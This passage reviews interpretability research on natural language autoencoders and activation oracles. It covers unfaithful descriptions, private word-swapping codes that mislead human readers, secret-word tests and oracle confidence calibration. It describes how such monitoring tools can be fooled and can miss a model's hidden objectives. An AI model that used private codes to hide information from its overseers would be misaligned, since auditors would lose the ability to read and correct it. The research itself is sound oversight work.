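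*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested 1,517 specific claims written by the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. A program changed one claim at a time to a false or different alternative and rebuilt the activation. Only about 2 per cent of the changes lowered the score noticeably. This is a lower bound, because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control experiment, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. But the descriptions as a whole clearly mattered. They scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect copy. Paraphrasing them reduced this to 0.75, while hiding all the content words reduced it to 0.04. The score seems to depend on the gist, which many words convey together, so no single detail matters much.

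This is partly because simple methods can't read many of the details from the activation. The verbaliser still has to write something specific, so it makes a plausible guess.

### When the two models develop a code

A false claim can also raise the score. Dingeto trained small models on stories built from a template, so every fact was known. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The NLA described her at a market with a mirror, and this description scored 0.94. Changing "market" or "mirror" to another word lowered the score by about 0.1, while changing the true word "Mia" lowered it by only 0.01. The reconstructor had apparently learned what the verbaliser tended to write for activations of this kind, and used the false words to rebuild the activation.

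All five of Dingeto's ordinary training runs produced such codes. To confirm that the codes were private, Dingeto rebuilt the activations with a reconstructor that had never seen this verbaliser's output. The share of coded claims that mattered to the score fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent, while true claims still mattered.

It is less clear how common private codes are in full-sized NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French, and the scores fell only slightly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found signs of a private convention in the NLA for Gemma 3 12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

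Denamganaï also proved that the score can't rule out such a convention. Suppose a verbaliser always wrote "postcode" where it should write "debts", and vice versa, and the reconstructor swapped the words back before rebuilding the activation. The rebuilt activations would be just as accurate as before, but readers would be misled, so even a high score based on those activations can't guarantee that a reader learns the truth.

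Denamganaï then measured what readers do learn. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a program wrote a true account of the conversation and several false ones that differed in one or two claims. A language model ranked these accounts using either the NLA's description or the conversation itself. On a scale where 0 is the result with shuffled evidence and 100 is a perfect ranking, the language model scored 92 to 100 with the conversation, but only 12 for Qwen and about 25 for Gemma with the description. Other automatic readers scored much higher, 58 to 74 for Qwen, on the easier task of recognising which conversation a description came from. The descriptions are therefore good enough to tell one conversation from another, but they rarely help a reader tell a true account from a similar false one.

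### Did the hint cause the answer?

Those accounts concerned what happened in a conversation, which anyone can check by reading it. Denamganaï also tested for a fact about the model's own decision, namely whether a hint had caused its answer to a multiple-choice question. Denamganaï checked this by running the model again without the hint. A simple classifier could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers could infer little from them about its effect.

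Bazzani and Mossing used a similar test. Qwen3-8B saw 30 questions in which a black square marked the correct option, followed by one in which the square marked a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge read the NLA's description of the activation at the square and decided whether the hint had caused the error. The judge's results improved early in training and then leveled off, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped.

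They suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. They also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and similar tools were no more help than the transcript alone in predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Denamganaï's classifier suggests instead that the information can be present but missing from the description. The two studies used different models and hints, so both could be right. Either way, NLAs currently do worst at inferring a decision from a state.

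### Four remedies

Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones, as judged by a language model that could check them against the text. The descriptions became substantially more accurate when this was used for only the last 50 rounds of training. When it was used throughout, they predictably became vague and full of hedges, since such claims are less likely to be judged false. This remedy also requires an answer key again, and it covers only claims that can be checked against the text.

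Lek and colleagues changed the score, pointing out that the usual one can fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and a description correctly rules out east and west. The reconstructor still has to choose between two opposite directions, so its expected squared error is 2, the same as without the description. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a blurred copy of the activation. If that copy points roughly north-east, ruling out east identifies the answer as north, and the verbaliser is rewarded.

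The table shows the share of claims that the source text contradicted or didn't support.

| Model | Anthropic's released NLA | Lek and colleagues' rerun of the usual method | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | Not available | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful for answering questions about the text. This is an improvement, but most claims were still unsupported.

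Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the model under study. During its training, small added components must predict chosen facts from its activations, which forces the model to keep those facts in a readable form. In the template stories, new NLAs then produced explanations that were almost always correct about the chosen facts, and no codes appeared. In Pythia-160M, a small real language model, 44 per cent of the words that the NLA reported as being in the text did appear there, compared with 6 per cent without RECAP.

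A simple classifier reading the activation did better than the NLA. It scored true claims above false ones 96 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent without RECAP. It also caught lies that Dingeto had selected to lower the reconstruction score as little as possible. But RECAP protects only facts that someone chose in advance. It must also continue during later training, because most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of Dingeto removing the extra components.

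Šekrst and Geld would keep the training unchanged and test the claims afterwards. They would list claims that identify a state separately from claims about what that state does, then edit the second kind one at a time. If an edit doesn't change the rebuilt activation, the score doesn't support the claim, and the NLA's user should mark it as unverified. If the activation does change, the researcher can add the difference to the model's own activation, as in the rabbit experiment, and see whether the model behaves as the claim implies. This is the only one of the four remedies that tests claims about a decision. It would need controls like those Eftekharizadeh proposed, and Šekrst and Geld haven't yet tried it.

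### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Unlike an NLA, it is trained on questions with known answers. Some are about a hidden instruction given to the model, and others are about the words just before or after the activation. Researchers can therefore score it on whether its answers are right, which avoids the problems with reconstruction. But nobody knows the answers to the questions researchers most want to ask.

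A right answer also doesn't prove that the oracle found it in the activation. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, describe a problem called text inversion, in which an oracle works out roughly what the surrounding text was and answers from that. If someone asked an oracle whether the applicant's debts had led to the refusal, it might infer that the text was a loan application listing high debts and answer "yes", as someone reading the application might. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the question encourages such guesses. Their oracles' scores moved by as much as 10 per cent when they reworded a question, and one oracle invented a confident explanation about memorable brand names.

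Testing an oracle on a secret word rules out text inversion, because the model is trained to give hints about the word without ever writing it, so the word isn't in the text for the oracle to reconstruct. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on 20 such words, with 6,000 questions each. Without the activations, no method could be right more than one time in 20. The oracles named the word in only 22 to 43 per cent of cases, but that is enough to show they were getting some information from the activations.

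That makes it important to know when to believe them. A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. Torrielli and colleagues compared several ways of producing confidence scores. The last three columns show how often a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one; 0.5 is what chance would give.

| Oracle | Correct in its own words | Correct when scoring the 20 words | Stated confidence | Agreement between 20 answers | Scoring the 20 words |
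|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

An oracle's stated confidence did not indicate whether its answer was right. Gemma 2 9B replied "100" almost every time, and Qwen3.6-27B stated higher confidence on average when it was wrong. Stated confidence differed from accuracy by 56 to 78 percentage points on average. Asking the same question 20 times and using the frequency of the most common answer as the confidence measure reduced the gap to between 6 and 18 points. Having the oracle score each of the 20 possible words also gave well-calibrated confidence, and it found the right word much more often because the oracle could no longer give a generic answer such as "secret" or "password".

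Bauer and colleagues obtained a similar result by keeping an answer only if at least 8 of 10 samples agreed. On a secret-word task, accuracy rose from 47 to 94 per cent, but only 19 per cent of the answers remained. They also trained oracles on questions designed to be hard to answer from the surrounding text. With this and other changes, the average score on their tests rose from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. On one task, explaining why a model was about to change its mind, even an older oracle did better than a model that could read the full text, but only when the oracle received the last 50 activations instead of one. Bauer and colleagues found that their improved oracles still often invented details.

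An oracle's failure to mention something is weak evidence that the activation doesn't represent it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words. In Torrielli and colleagues' results, for example, scoring the candidate words found the secret word about a quarter of the time even when none of an oracle's 20 answers named it.

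Scoring candidates requires a list of possible answers, and tuning the confidence requires examples with known answers. Torrielli and colleagues point out that an auditor looking for a hidden objective has neither. The auditor can still sample repeatedly, but if the oracle's answer is a guess from the context, it may well be the same every time.
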